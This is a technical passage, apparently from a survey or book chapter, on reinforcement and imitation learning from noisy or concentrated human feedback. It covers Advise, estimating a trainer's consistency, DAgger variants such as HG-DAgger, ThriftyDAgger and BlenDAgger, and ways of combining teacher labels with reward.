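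Several features of the tests favoured Advise. The teacher was a program that followed a hand-made list of optimal actions, and its mistakes were random, as the formula assumes. Advise also received the true value of C. Griffith and colleagues tuned the other methods for perfect feedback and kept those settings throughout. They also altered the rewards so that each state had only one optimal action.

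However, the need for tuning is a disadvantage of the other methods. In Frogger, reward shaping could send the agent into endless loops if a mark was worth more than one point. On a larger Frogger board with 33,360 states, the three other methods had almost no effect on learning with their old settings, while Advise still helped without adjustment.

Griffith and colleagues also tested Advise with wrong values of C. When the true value was 0.8, assuming 0.55 wasted most of the feedback. Assuming 1.0 made learning faster than using the true value, presumably because independent errors soon cancel out and a learner that assumes every label is correct follows the majority earlier. They warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare.

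Consistency matters so much because the information in a mark falls quickly as C approaches 0.5. If an action has an even chance of being optimal, a mark at C = 0.8 gives 0.28 bits of information about whether it is, while a mark at C = 0.55 gives only 0.007. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) reports tests that fit this calculation. Making a trainer's advice more consistent improved the results far more than making it more frequent, and more advice from an inconsistent trainer slightly lowered the reward.

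### Estimating how reliable a teacher is

Outside a simulation, nobody knows C in advance. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, extended Advise to several trainers and estimated a separate C for each while the agent was learning. For one trainer's marks on one action, the procedure is:

1. Start with C = 0.5, at which marks have no influence.
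2. Compute P, the probability that the action is optimal, from the policy learned from reward and the trainer's marks, weighted by the current C.
3. Set C to (P × number of "right" marks + (1 − P) × number of "wrong" marks) / total number of marks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until C stops changing.

A running average over the actions the agent takes then gives a single C for the trainer. An action gets more weight if it has many marks and if the agent has already learned something from reward about the state where it took the action.

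Suppose the robot has learned from reward that left has only a 0.1 probability of being optimal. One trainer marked left "wrong" four times and "right" once, so the first pass gives a C of (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 4)/5 = 0.74. Another trainer marked it "right" four times and "wrong" once, which gives a C of 0.26. Because this is below 0.5, Advise now counts this trainer's "right" as evidence against an action.

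Yamagata and colleagues tested the method in the small Pac-Man game with eight simulated trainers, whose true consistency, C, ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. The estimates of C converged to the true values for all eight trainers, and the agent learned faster than with reward alone or with C fixed at 0.8 for every trainer.

Tests with one trainer at a time showed how harmful a wrong fixed value of C can be. If the true C is 0.2, ten marks on the best action give a Δ of −6 on average. A learner that assumes 0.8 then cuts that action's weight to 1/4,096 of an unmarked one's. When the learner estimated C instead, trainers at 0.2 and 0.8 were about equally helpful. By the same logic, a trainer who is always wrong is as useful as a perfect one once the learner knows this, because a mark has only two possible values. By contrast, if a trainer names an exit and is always wrong, the robot can rule out that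 exit but still has to choose among the other three.

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) replaced the single estimate of C with a probability distribution, which makes the method more cautious when there are few marks. Its agents again did poorly with C fixed at 0.8 when the true value was 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2, and did well when they estimated it. The best result came from a trainer whose C was 0.8 and an agent that assumed this value, so estimating C worsens performance when the designer already knows it.

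They also simulated insulin dosing for people with type 1 diabetes, using four artificial trainers with consistencies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Marks on randomly chosen actions raised the share of time that a virtual adult's blood glucose stayed in the healthy range from 61% to 80%, measured over all of training. Neither group tested human trainers.

In both methods, reward helps show which teachers are right. Without it, the labels may fit two opposite explanations equally well. If three teachers always approve of going straight and disapprove of going left, while two others do the reverse, the three could be reliable and the two consistently wrong, or the other way round.

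*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for teachers who compare whole stretches of behaviour. The method learns a reward function together with a trust value for each teacher, which can be positive, near zero or negative. Reversing the reward function and every trust value leaves the fit to the data unchanged, so the method depends on most teachers being reliable. When most were, it chose the correct direction in about 99% of the synthetic tests.

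Estimating one C per teacher doesn't correct for steady bias. Suppose a teacher is always wrong at the loading dock, which accounts for a tenth of the marks, and always right elsewhere. The estimate of C is 0.9, and after three mistaken "right" marks at the dock the formula gives a probability of 0.999 that a bad action is optimal. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating C separately for groups of states, which would help here but leave fewer marks for each estimate. Their running average gradually forgets old estimates, so it can follow a trainer who becomes careless, but it doesn't remove the marks the trainer gave earlier.

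Other methods try to tolerate mistakes without rating the teacher. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) filters out suspicious labels, and it learned from good/bad feedback with up to 40% noise in three test domains. Li and colleagues made learning from noisy corrections more robust by training on sets of actions instead of exact targets.

### Labelling without being in control

Simulated slips may be a poor model of human error. DAgger-style methods ask people to say what a robot should have done while it was in control, which is difficult. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* with ten students who knew about robotics, using a task in which a robot arm had to push one object away from a cluster of four.

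Each student first steered the arm through 20 demonstrations with a game controller. For one policy, the student then steered 40 more demonstrations. For the other, the student watched 40 half-speed videos of the robot's attempts, in two rounds of 20, and used a mouse to enter the movement the robot should have made at each point. The policies trained only on steered demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained partly on video labels succeeded about 40% of the time.

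One plausible explanation is that the robot's attempts led to awkward positions from which it had to back up or turn sharply, so the policy had more to learn. Another is that the labels were worse. To check the labels, Laskey and colleagues asked five of the students to steer the arm through five demonstrations each and then reproduce their own commands in the labelling program. The correlation between the two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending or retracting the arm.

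This check rules out unfamiliar positions as the cause, since the students were labelling their own demonstrations. But they had switched from a controller to a mouse and could no longer see the effect of a command, so their labels may have differed from what they would do even if they understood the task perfectly. A correlation also can't show whether the errors were random or repeated, and more videos won't help if a student always misjudges how far the arm moves.

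In simulation, Laskey and colleagues found that random errors averaged out. They replaced 30% of the labels in a grid world with randomly chosen actions, and a flexible learner still matched the faultless supervisor's performance, though it needed more data. With five possible actions, about 76% of the labels for a state were still correct and each wrong action made up only about 6%, so the correct action was easy to identify.

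Labels can also conflict when all of them are correct. Laskey and colleagues show this with a robot that makes three choices in a row and can learn only "always left" or "always right". The supervisor wants it to go left at all three forks. But if the robot goes right at the first fork, the best choice at the next two is also right. A robot that always goes right therefore receives the labels left, right, right. Two of the three labels match what it already does, so it never changes, however much data it collects.

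Ordinary demonstrations avoid this problem because most of them show the supervisor going left three times in a row. In the proof, the supervisor accidentally takes the right-hand branch up to a quarter of the time. The robot starts out wrong only if this happens in more than three quarters of the initial demonstrations. At the highest accident rate, the risk is 25% with one demonstration and 0.4% with four. A learner that could choose different actions in different states wouldn't have this problem.

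### Critiques and advice from the same people

*Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019) compared two ways of teaching an agent by voice. Twenty-four participants, aged 18 to 62, trained two agents to rescue an injured person in a Minecraft-like game while avoiding radiation. One agent used Advise and learned from spoken praise and criticism. The other took directions such as "left" or "up", followed each one for several steps, and remembered that direction for the states it passed through.

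Participants found the agent that took directions less frustrating, more intelligent, quicker to respond and clearer in how it used their input. It also earned more reward and needed less training time, although participants gave both agents about the same number of instructions.

The advice agent copes well when a teacher changes their mind. It stores only the latest direction for each state, so a single new instruction replaces the old one. In Advise, a teacher who has called an action "right" ten times must call it "wrong" eleven times before the count turns negative. But storing only the latest direction doesn't protect the agent from a teacher's mistakes. If one direction in five is wrong, the stored direction will be wrong a fifth of the time, however often the teacher repeats the lesson. A designer could compromise by giving older marks less weight. If each new mark reduces the weight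 of all earlier ones by a tenth, five "wrong" marks are enough to outweigh the ten "right" ones.

The study can't show how much this feature contributed, because the two agents also differed in other ways. A direction contains more information than a critique, and the agent that took directions obeyed them at once. That agent had to recognise only four words, whereas participants could phrase their critiques as they liked. A program trained on film reviews sorted the critiques into positive and negative, and any critique it misread became a label that the teacher had never given.

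Krening and Feigh also found that simulated teachers can be misleading. In one simulation, more advice made the agent perform worse because it kept walking into walls when an instruction stayed in effect too long. The program giving the advice rarely corrected the agent, but a person watching would have. Results with simulated teachers can therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic, and they were too pessimistic with Cederborg and colleagues' simulated expert.

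### When reward can expose a bad label

Practice for reward can make up for bad advice, as it did for User 3's misleading marks in the battle game. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz use reward to check individual marks. For each action and mark, their algorithm, REPaIR, records the highest total reward of any episode in which they occurred. It then scales these totals from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). The scaled value is the trust score for a "good" mark, and 1 minus that value is the trust score for a "bad" one.

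REPaIR keeps marks with high trust (above 0.35 when used with Advise), reverses those with very low trust (below 0.05) and drops the rest. Suppose the robot's best total was 10 after going straight, 4 after turning left and 0 after stopping, and all its other totals were between 0 and 10.

| Exit | Best total | "Good" mark | "Bad" mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10 | trust 1.0, kept | trust 0, becomes "good" |
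| Left | 4 | trust 0.4, kept | trust 0.6, kept |
| Stop | 0 | trust 0, becomes "bad" | trust 1.0, kept |

The check catches large mistakes but accepts either opinion about the detour. It also uses the best episode, so one lucky run can make praise for a poor action look justified.

In the simulated tests, an agent sorted objects into two bins. A fixed share of the states always received wrong marks, so averaging could not have removed the errors. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues compared Advise plus REPaIR, with C set to 0.8, against Advise alone at ten settings of C. With correct marks in 40% of states, the combination beat all ten. With correct marks in 80%, it beat five, matched three and lost to two.

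Many of those ten settings were far from the truth, so they were easy to beat. Against a harder baseline, a learner that ignored the teacher and used reward alone, the combination did significantly better only when at least 60% of the states had correct marks. With a worse teacher, the filter limited the damage, but the marks still didn't help. In a test on a real robot arm, where a camera system judged each move towards a cup, the combination had the highest average score, but with only five runs per method the differences were not statistically significant.

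Reward can reveal a mistaken label only if the robot tries the labeled action. A mistaken "good" makes the robot more likely to try the action and see the result, while a mistaken "bad" makes it less likely. At C = 0.8, five mistaken "bad" labels on the right-hand exit would reduce its probability from 0.15 to about 1 in 5,800, and the robot might never find out that the exit was fine. The effect on reward must also be large enough to detect in a reasonable number of runs.

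The reward function must also be correct and cover what the teacher cares about. In Krening and Feigh's game, the shortest route passed close to the radiation and earned 102 points, while a safer route earned 100. A teacher who steers the agent along the safer route is giving wrong labels according to the reward, but the agent is learning exactly what that teacher wants. Krening and Feigh therefore let human advice override reward wherever it is available, which leaves the agent with no defence against bad advice. Yamagata and colleagues recommend checking the reward function as well as the trainer when the trainer's estimated consistency is low.

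## Labels concentrated on a few states

Even a teacher who is always right can mislead a robot if all the labels come from the same few states. People comment on what they notice, and a near miss at the loading dock is more noticeable than a slow turn in an aisle. A teacher who can take control does so when something goes wrong and gives no labels the rest of the time. Labelling every action would take too long. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that a 30-second task with 20 commands per second would need 600 labels per attempt.

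The labels become more concentrated as the robot improves. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) trained a driving policy through takeovers, and the last round produced fewer labels than planned because the car rarely got into trouble.

### What a label at the dock edge does elsewhere

Some concentration of labels is useful. In the loading-dock example, the penalty is 0.5 for a swerve and about 100 for a fall near the start of a run. Suppose a run has 100 steps, one of them at the edge, and the robot errs with probability 0.1 at each step. A label that corrects the step at the edge reduces the expected penalty by 0.1 × 100 = 10 per run, while a label that corrects a step in an aisle reduces it by 0.05. Correcting all 99 remaining steps would reduce it by only 4.95.

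A policy learns weights on features rather than storing labels state by state, and different states share features. For example, yellow paint may mark the floor both at the dock edge, where the robot should brake, and in one aisle, where it should drive on. Suppose the score for braking is the sum of two weights, one for yellow paint and one for the place, and the probability of braking is 1 / (1 + exp(−score)). The teacher labels the dock edge "brake" and never comments on the aisle. Each training step raises the paint weight and the dock's weight equally, so each contributes half of the increase in the dock's braking score.

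| | Dock edge | Aisle |
|---|---|---|
| Right action | brake | drive on |
| Score before training | −2 | −2 |
| Rise from the shared paint weight | 3 | 3 |
| Rise from the place's own weight | 3 | 0 |
| Score after training | 4 | 1 |
| Probability of braking before | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Probability of braking after | 0.98 | 0.73 |

The robot now stops in the aisle almost three-quarters of the time, although every label was correct. The same generalization would help at a second dock with the same paint, where the robot would probably brake before anyone had labelled its actions there. The labels from the first dock don't distinguish the aisle from the second dock. A few "drive on" labels in the aisle would, but a teacher who labels only mistakes won't give any until the robot has started to stop there.

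### The teacher chooses when to step in

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the teacher takes over when the robot enters an unsafe state and returns control once the robot is safe again. After each round, the algorithm retrains the policy on the original demonstrations and the steps the teacher controlled.

Kelly and colleagues designed HG-DAgger this way because the original DAgger is hard for human experts to work with. If control switches at random, drivers' steering only sometimes takes effect, which feels like a delay and can lead them to overcorrect. In the tests, a car had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. All methods started from a policy cloned from 10,000 labels, then collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, whose results became unstable in later rounds as the learner drove more of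 the time. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy left the road six times and hit one obstacle, DAgger's policy left the road once and hit one obstacle, and HG-DAgger's did neither. Kelly and colleagues consider the real-car data too limited to be more than suggestive.

The rule fails when the teacher doesn't spot the danger in time. It also requires constant attention, so one person can't supervise many robots.

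Takeovers can indicate when a robot should ask for help. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks as the policy, recorded how much the networks disagreed at each takeover, and averaged the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. The finished policy had about a twelfth as many collisions per metre when it started in states with disagreement below the threshold as when it started in states above it.

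### The robot chooses when to ask

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, use two thresholds to decide who acts. The robot may act only if

- the squared distance between its average action and the expert's action is at most τ, and
- the variance of its networks' actions is at most χ.

The first condition alone would be too strict in open space, where a large deviation is harmless, and too loose beside a wall. Menda and colleagues use the variance, which they call doubt, as a proxy for distance from danger. They assume that experts avoid dangerous states, so an unfamiliar state is more likely to be dangerous.

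Checking the first condition requires the expert's action, which the expert supplies at every step, according to *CubeDAgger* (2025). EnsembleDAgger therefore improves safety without saving much of a human expert's time. Using doubt alone would save time but miss mistakes the networks share. For example, if all the networks steer at 0 in a bend where 0.5 is right, the variance is zero.

In *TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025), the expert takes over when the robot gets too far from the centre of a tube around the states that the expert typically visits, rather than when doubt is high. The method turns into behaviour cloning if the tube is too narrow, and training ends before the policy is good if it is too wide.

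Familiar states can also be hard. When a robot has to thread a ring over a peg, every demonstration covers the last few centimetres, but a small error there ruins the attempt. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds an estimate of risk. A second network predicts the discounted probability that the robot will complete the task from its current state, and the risk is 1 minus this prediction. The robot asks for help if either novelty (again measured by the variance) or risk exceeds its threshold. It takes back control once its action is close to the teacher's and the risk is below the median for past states.

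The designer sets a budget, such as 1% of steps, and the algorithm sets one threshold for novelty and one for risk so that 1% of the states visited so far exceed each. Since either threshold can trigger a request, the total can reach twice the budget. In the ring task, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, or 1.94% together. Hoque and colleagues compare the novelty and risk rates separately with the 1% budget.

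The table gives the simulation results for that task. In SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, the teacher takes over when the predicted gap between the robot's action and the teacher's is large, and the takeovers last longer in LazyDAgger. The last column counts only successful training episodes.

| Method | Successes in 100 attempts without help | Human actions per training episode |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24 | n/a |
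| SafeDAgger | 24 | 19.8 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 13.2 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 | 7.8 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 | 35.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 43.6 |

ThriftyDAgger did best, but it also collected about twice as many labels per episode as HG-DAgger, so the result doesn't prove that it chose better states. The number of labels can't fully explain the result either, because the version of ThriftyDAgger without novelty collected 35.1 actions per episode and succeeded less often than HG-DAgger.

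A study in which ten people each supervised three simulated robots is stronger evidence for letting the robot ask for help. The robots completed an average of 9.2 insertions with ThriftyDAgger, while participants also played a memory game, and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, while participants only watched the robots and stepped in.

If a robot has a fixed budget and asks for labels only in the riskiest 1% of states, it keeps asking even after it has mastered the task, and it asks far too rarely when it is in trouble at every fifth step.

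### Spending advice where the stakes are high

A state's risk of failure doesn't show how much a label there could change the outcome. Lisa Torrey and Matthew Taylor addressed this in 2013 by measuring a state's importance as its highest action value minus its lowest. Their teacher can give advice only a fixed number of times, and does so whenever a state's importance exceeds a threshold, until the advice runs out.

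At the junction, where the action values are 10, 10, 4 and 0, the importance is 10. In a wide corridor where every action is worth between 9.5 and 10, it is 0.5, so the teacher saves the advice. But the measure counts the worst action even if the learner would never take it. A robot that never stops at the junction can gain at most 6 from advice there. Torrey and Taylor's remedy is for the teacher to advise only when the learner's intended action is a mistake. If the threshold is too low, the budget runs out early. The teacher must also know the action values, which is realistic for a trained program but not for most people.

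### Predicting the takeover itself

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows that a robot's estimated uncertainty can be too low when it needs help and too high when it doesn't. In a driving simulator, a car in front turned suddenly and the expert stepped in, but the uncertainty of the robot's networks stayed below the threshold for requesting help. Elsewhere, high uncertainty triggered a request in a curve that the robot could already drive.

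AIM trains a network to predict when the expert would intervene. In each state with an expert label, the target is −1 for the expert's action and +1 for the robot's current action, provided the two differ by more than a tolerance. The robot requests help when the prediction exceeds the 95th percentile of predictions for its past states. As the robot learns, the +1 targets disappear, so it requests help less often.

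With 2,000 steps of expert time, AIM reached a success rate of 82%, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger, 60% for EnsembleDAgger and 61% for HG-DAgger. The expert reached 84%. For HG-DAgger, the 2,000 steps included time when the expert was only watching, so HG-DAgger received about 900 labels, while AIM received about 1,900. Including the watching is a fair way to count a person's time, but it means the two methods weren't compared on equal numbers of labels.

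The experts in these tests were neural networks. In the first two runs, the expert chose when to intervene, and Cai and colleagues programmed it to do so whenever its action differed enough from the robot's. The same rule produces AIM's training targets. People who step in for other reasons, such as nerves or boredom, may be harder to predict.

A request also needn't lead to a full takeover. In *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025), an uncertain robot shows the teacher its planned action. If the teacher says "good", that action becomes a label and no demonstration is needed. Otherwise, the teacher supplies the right action. The robot also makes some requests at random, which can reveal mistakes in states where it is confident. The method suits decisions such as where to grasp an object, but not low-level control, because a teacher couldn't approve 20 motor commands a second.

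### How much each correction should count

The labels' influence depends on how the training loss weights them. Suppose a recording has 10,000 steps, and the teacher drove for 200 of them. The corrections make up 2% of the training examples, so if all steps have equal weight, the policy mostly learns to repeat what it did before.

Mandlekar and colleagues fill half of every training batch with corrected steps and the other half with the remaining steps. Here, with 200 corrected steps and 9,800 others, that is the same as giving each corrected step 49 times the weight of any other step. On average, each corrected step is drawn about 25 times in 10,000 draws, and each other step about once in 20,000.

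The drawback of balanced batches is clearest when the network can't distinguish the corrected steps from the others. If the teacher steered at 0.5 in 2% of the steps and the robot steered at 0 in the rest, minimising the squared error gives a command of 0.01 with equal weights and 0.25 with balanced batches. Balancing therefore strengthens the correction where the robot needs it, but it also strengthens it in other states that share features with the corrected ones, and it makes a mistaken correction count 49 times as much as an uncorrected step.

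HG-DAgger avoids the imbalance by discarding the robot's own steps, but then only the original demonstrations keep the policy close to its old behaviour. The policy may forget what already worked and make new mistakes in states where it has no corrections. Mandlekar and colleagues keep the robot's steps to prevent this. A policy that still behaves much as before will also reach the states where the teacher has supplied corrections.

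The experiments used two simulated robot-arm tasks, threading a rod through a ring and loading a coffee machine. The policies started from 30 demonstrations, and each method received the same amount of new human data. The table shows success rates in per cent, from one operator for threading and averaged over three operators for coffee.

| Training | Threading | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations only | 58.0 | 52.0 |
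| More full demonstrations | 76.7 | 64.9 |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3 | 69.6 |
| All steps, equal weight | 74.7 | n/a |
| All steps, balanced batches | 87.3 | 87.5 |

Takeovers were no better than ordinary demonstrations in the threading task until the training balanced them. A second test rules out better data collection as the explanation for the improvement. When Mandlekar and colleagues applied the balanced method to the recordings from HG-DAgger, it reached 87.3% in threading and 85.6% with the coffee machine. All these scores come from the best of many saved versions of each policy, so they are somewhat optimistic.

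Repeating the robot's own actions helps only if they were reasonable. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used the same balancing in simulation, but on a real robot it made the policy worse, probably because the robot drove worse unassisted than it had in simulation. They replaced the robot's own actions with the original demonstrations.

Balancing also helps when demonstrations are short. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated car that sometimes failed to pull away at the start, although its teacher had demonstrated this several times. Pulling away takes only a moment, so the car's own steps far outnumbered the demonstrated ones. In one of the paper's driving tasks, the success rate fell from 73% to 33% without balanced batches.

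### Spreading marks to unlabelled states

Weighting changes how much a label counts but doesn't produce any labels for other states. Proxy value propagation, the method of Peng and colleagues, does this with a value function. During a takeover, it records both the human's action and the action the robot would have taken. It trains a network Q(s, a) towards +1 for the first and −1 for the second. For every recorded step, with or without a takeover, it also trains the network towards

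Q(s, a) = γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) in the next state s′,

where γ is the discount factor. This is the standard update of Q-learning with the reward left out. The policy then chooses the action with the highest value, as it would in ordinary reinforcement learning.

Suppose the teacher takes over in a bend and γ is 0.9. The teacher's steering has a value of 1 and the robot's has −1. The unlabelled action that led into the bend gets 0.9, the one before it 0.81, and the one ten steps before the takeover about 0.35. These values indicate how soon an action leads to a state where the robot knows an action the teacher endorsed, and they include no estimate of any task reward.

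In this formula, only the +1 spreads backwards, because the maximum is always at the teacher's action. If the teacher always rescues the robot after a bad turn, that turn therefore gets 0.9 and no penalty. The driving tasks use the policy's own choice instead of the maximum, so the −1 can also spread backwards as long as the policy still prefers the rejected action.

Using the marks directly as rewards would not work. The robot never took the rejected action, so nobody knows which state it would have led to. The learner could also collect +1 by provoking takeovers.

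In a driving test where people taught using a keyboard, Peng and colleagues' policy succeeded in 86% of runs after 40,000 steps, of which people had driven about 14,600. Without the spreading, it succeeded in 22%. Mandlekar and colleagues' balanced method reached 47% and HG-DAgger 5%. The best reinforcement learner reached 82%, but it needed a million steps and a programmed reward.

The size of this advantage depends on the setting. With a neural expert and 2,000 steps of expert time, Cai and colleagues measured success rates of 62% for proxy value propagation and 61% for HG-DAgger in the same simulator. In Li and colleagues' robot-arm tests, proxy value propagation mostly failed. Spreading still helped Cai and colleagues' own method, which uses the same update to anticipate takeovers. Its success rate fell from 82% to 57% when they removed the update.

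### Takeovers that leave the policy's states

Long takeovers can also concentrate the labels on the wrong states. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* argues that a teacher who controls the robot for a long stretch may take it far from the states it would reach alone. The labels then come from the teacher's route, as in behaviour cloning. The paper tests a remedy, but it doesn't measure how far human takeovers stray from the states the robot would reach alone.

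The method adds artificial examples after the takeover has been recorded, so it doesn't disturb the teacher. It shifts the recorded states by random amounts and labels each shifted state with a smooth path back to the teacher's route. The size of the shifts depends on the policy's own errors, which the method estimates by comparing the policy's predicted actions with the recorded ones and simulating runs that mix the two.

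In the experiments, a planning program acted as the expert and intervened when the robot was about to collide or had stalled. In one task, a three-jointed arm in a two-dimensional simulation had to reach a target between obstacles. Behaviour cloning from 500 demonstrations succeeded 68.0% of the time. HG-DAgger's success rate rose from 79.9% after one round of takeovers to 87.3% after five. The calibrated examples added 2.8 percentage points on average, about as much as the best fixed amount of noise. A designer could find that amount only by trying several, and it shrank as the policy improved.

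The second task was to reach a lever in a cluttered engine room. After one round, HG-DAgger succeeded 57.4% of the time, no better than behaviour cloning at 58.0%. Most failures were collisions in the first second, where takeovers had provided little data. With the calibrated examples, the success rate was 68.8% after one round and 63.4% after two. The standard errors were 4 to 6 points, so the gain is uncertain. The artificial examples were also imperfect because they changed the recorded joint positions but reused the original camera image.

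BlenDAgger keeps the robot's policy partly in control during the takeover. The robot executes

(1 − α) × the teacher's action + α × the policy's action,

and this blend becomes the label. The robot's share, α, is larger when the two actions are similar and the current state resembles the training data. It shrinks when the teacher pushes the controls harder. For example, with a similarity of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.8, a gentle push at a fifth of full strength gives an α of about 0.64, while a full push brings it almost to zero. In practice, the robot's share averaged about half.

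Smith and colleagues compared this with HG-DAgger on two real tasks, putting a can in a cupboard and scooping almonds into a bag. Each policy started from 45 demonstrations and went through five rounds of 15 episodes with takeovers. Both methods used balanced training and the same smoothing at the start of a takeover.

| Task | Attempts | BlenDAgger | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard (real) | 20 | 70% | 40% |
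| Almonds (real) | 20 | 50% | 15% |
| Preparing coffee (simulated) | 100 | 27% | 19% |
| Microwave (simulated) | 100 | 12% | 5% |
| Pick and place (simulated) | 100 | about 90% | about 90% |

BlenDAgger succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts at the cupboard task, against 8 of 20 for the comparison method. Chance alone could produce a gap that large about one time in nine, but BlenDAgger was ahead in every round on both real tasks, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The two teachers had co-written the paper and knew which method they were using.

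The reason blending helps is less clear. With blending, the jumps in the robot's commands at the start and end of takeovers were 57% smaller, and the corrected paths were 14% closer to earlier training data. But with the two expert teachers, there was no good evidence that the robot spent less time in highly unfamiliar states.

Blended labels can also hold the policy back later, as the targets in deep COACH can. If the teacher steers at 0.5, the policy steers at 0 and α is 0.5, the label is only 0.25. In a simulated test, though, training on the teacher's part of the blend alone gave a slightly lower success rate after three rounds (23%) than training on the blend (27%).

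Fourteen people with little experience of robots also taught the two real tasks. They finished faster with BlenDAgger and spent fewer steps intervening, although they didn't rate the work as easier. Policies trained on their data improved less than policies trained on the experts' data. In the almond task, training on the novices' HG-DAgger takeovers reduced the policy's full success rate to zero, whereas training on their blended corrections improved it.

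## Adding reward to go beyond the teacher

Weighting and placing labels better brings a robot's behaviour closer to what its teacher wants, but a policy that fits its labels perfectly only does what the teacher endorses. Suppose a gap between two racks would save the warehouse robot 20 seconds, but the teacher wrongly believes the robot won't fit through. The teacher marks every turn towards the gap as bad, so a robot that learns only from these marks will never go through the gap. A reward for fast delivery could expose the mistake, because the reward doesn't depend on what the teacher believes.

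Some learners have beaten their teachers without any reward. A learner that follows the majority of a careless teacher's labels avoids the teacher's random mistakes. A learner can also benefit from a teacher who judges better than they perform, which may be how the Deep TAMER agent outperformed its trainers. In both cases, the learner is limited by the teacher's judgment rather than their skill at the controls, so neither learner would correct the teacher's wrong opinion of the gap.

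AggreVaTe, which learns from the expert's cost-to-go, can also beat its expert, but not by much. *Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement* (Cheng, Yan and colleagues, 2018) points out that it generally can't do better than a one-step improvement, in which the learner picks the best action assuming the expert takes over afterwards. Suppose the expert's route takes 60 seconds and a shortcut takes 40, but the shortcut needs two turns in a row that the expert never makes. If the expert took over after the first turn, it would drive back, and the run would take 70 seconds. AggreVaTe therefore learns to avoid the first turn. A reinforcement learner evaluates that turn by what it does next itself, so the turn shortens the average run if the learner makes the second turn more than a third of the time and otherwise drives back.

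### When label and reward disagree for good

At the junction, suppose the teacher always labels "left" as the right action, although left is worth 4 and straight is worth 10. To keep the calculation short, the robot has only these two exits, and p is its probability of going left. If a designer puts both sources into one objective with a fixed label weight w, the robot maximises

10 − 6p + w log p.

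The first two terms are the expected return and the last is the label's log-probability. The maximum is at p = w/6, or at p = 1 if w is 6 or more. For w up to 6, following the label lowers the robot's average return by exactly w points, and further training doesn't reduce this shortfall.

| Combination | Final probability of left | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 1 | 4 |
| One objective, w = 3 | 0.50 | 7 |
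| One objective, w = 1 | 0.17 | 9 |
| Label weight fades to zero | 0 | 10 |
| Labels first, then reward only | 0 | 10 |
| Labels only guide exploration | 0 | 10 |

The last three results require the robot to keep trying straight despite the labels. These three combinations also depart from the teacher's labels when the teacher is right and the reward is wrong. In Krening and Feigh's rescue game, the safer route earned 2 points less than the one past the radiation. If the game is treated as a single choice with w = 1, the robot takes the safer route half the time under a fixed weight, but eventually goes past the radiation on every run under a fading weight. Judah and colleagues' method of choosing the weight by reward has the same weakness.

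A designer can also multiply the advice into the policy, as Advise does. *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens when the advice is permanently wrong. Suppose the advice gives a bad action a weight of 0.99 and a good one 0.01. A policy gradient method, which directly raises the probability of actions that led to high returns, can overcome this by pushing its own probability for the good action towards 1. A learner that always keeps a probability of 0.001 for exploring the bad action would still take it about 9% of the time. Learning to overcome the advice also takes a while, because a robot that starts with even odds at first takes the good action only once in a hundred tries.

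Orders are different because the agent can't ignore them. In an example by Plisnier and colleagues, an agent can collect 1 point at once or move to a second state, where one action earns 10 points and the other loses 10, but a mistaken teacher always forces the losing action. A Q-learning agent still moves to the second state, because Q-learning values each state as if the agent were free to take the best action there. A policy gradient agent learns from the returns it actually gets, so it takes the 1 point and avoids the state where the teacher interferes.

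They also compared advice with reward in a simulated building of five rooms. A program acted as the teacher, and its help stopped partway through training. An agent given 700 pieces of advice did slightly better than one given 10,000 punishments added to its reward.

### Labels first, reward later

Cheng and colleagues' method, LOKI (locally optimal search after K-step imitation), imitates an expert for K rounds and then switches to a policy gradient method for the rest of training. As in DAgger, the expert labels the states the learner reaches, here with action probabilities, and the loss measures how far the learner's probabilities are from the expert's. The loss is zero when the two match, so imitation alone doesn't train the learner to outperform the expert.

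LOKI picks the switching round K at random because this kind of imitation, like DAgger, guarantees good policies only on average over the rounds. It draws K from a range with probability proportional to K^d, which favours later rounds. With a range of 10 to 20 and d = 3, it has a 19% chance of switching after round 20 and a 2.4% chance of switching after round 10.

LOKI guarantees that, at the switch from imitation to policy gradient, the learner's expected cost is at most slightly higher than the expert's if the policy class can copy the expert and the imitation phase is long enough. It also guarantees that the learner then improves almost as if policy gradient had started from the expert's own policy. Policy gradient leads only to a local optimum, though, so LOKI could still miss the two-turn shortcut. Just after imitation, the robot hardly ever makes the second turn, so reward discourages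 the first.

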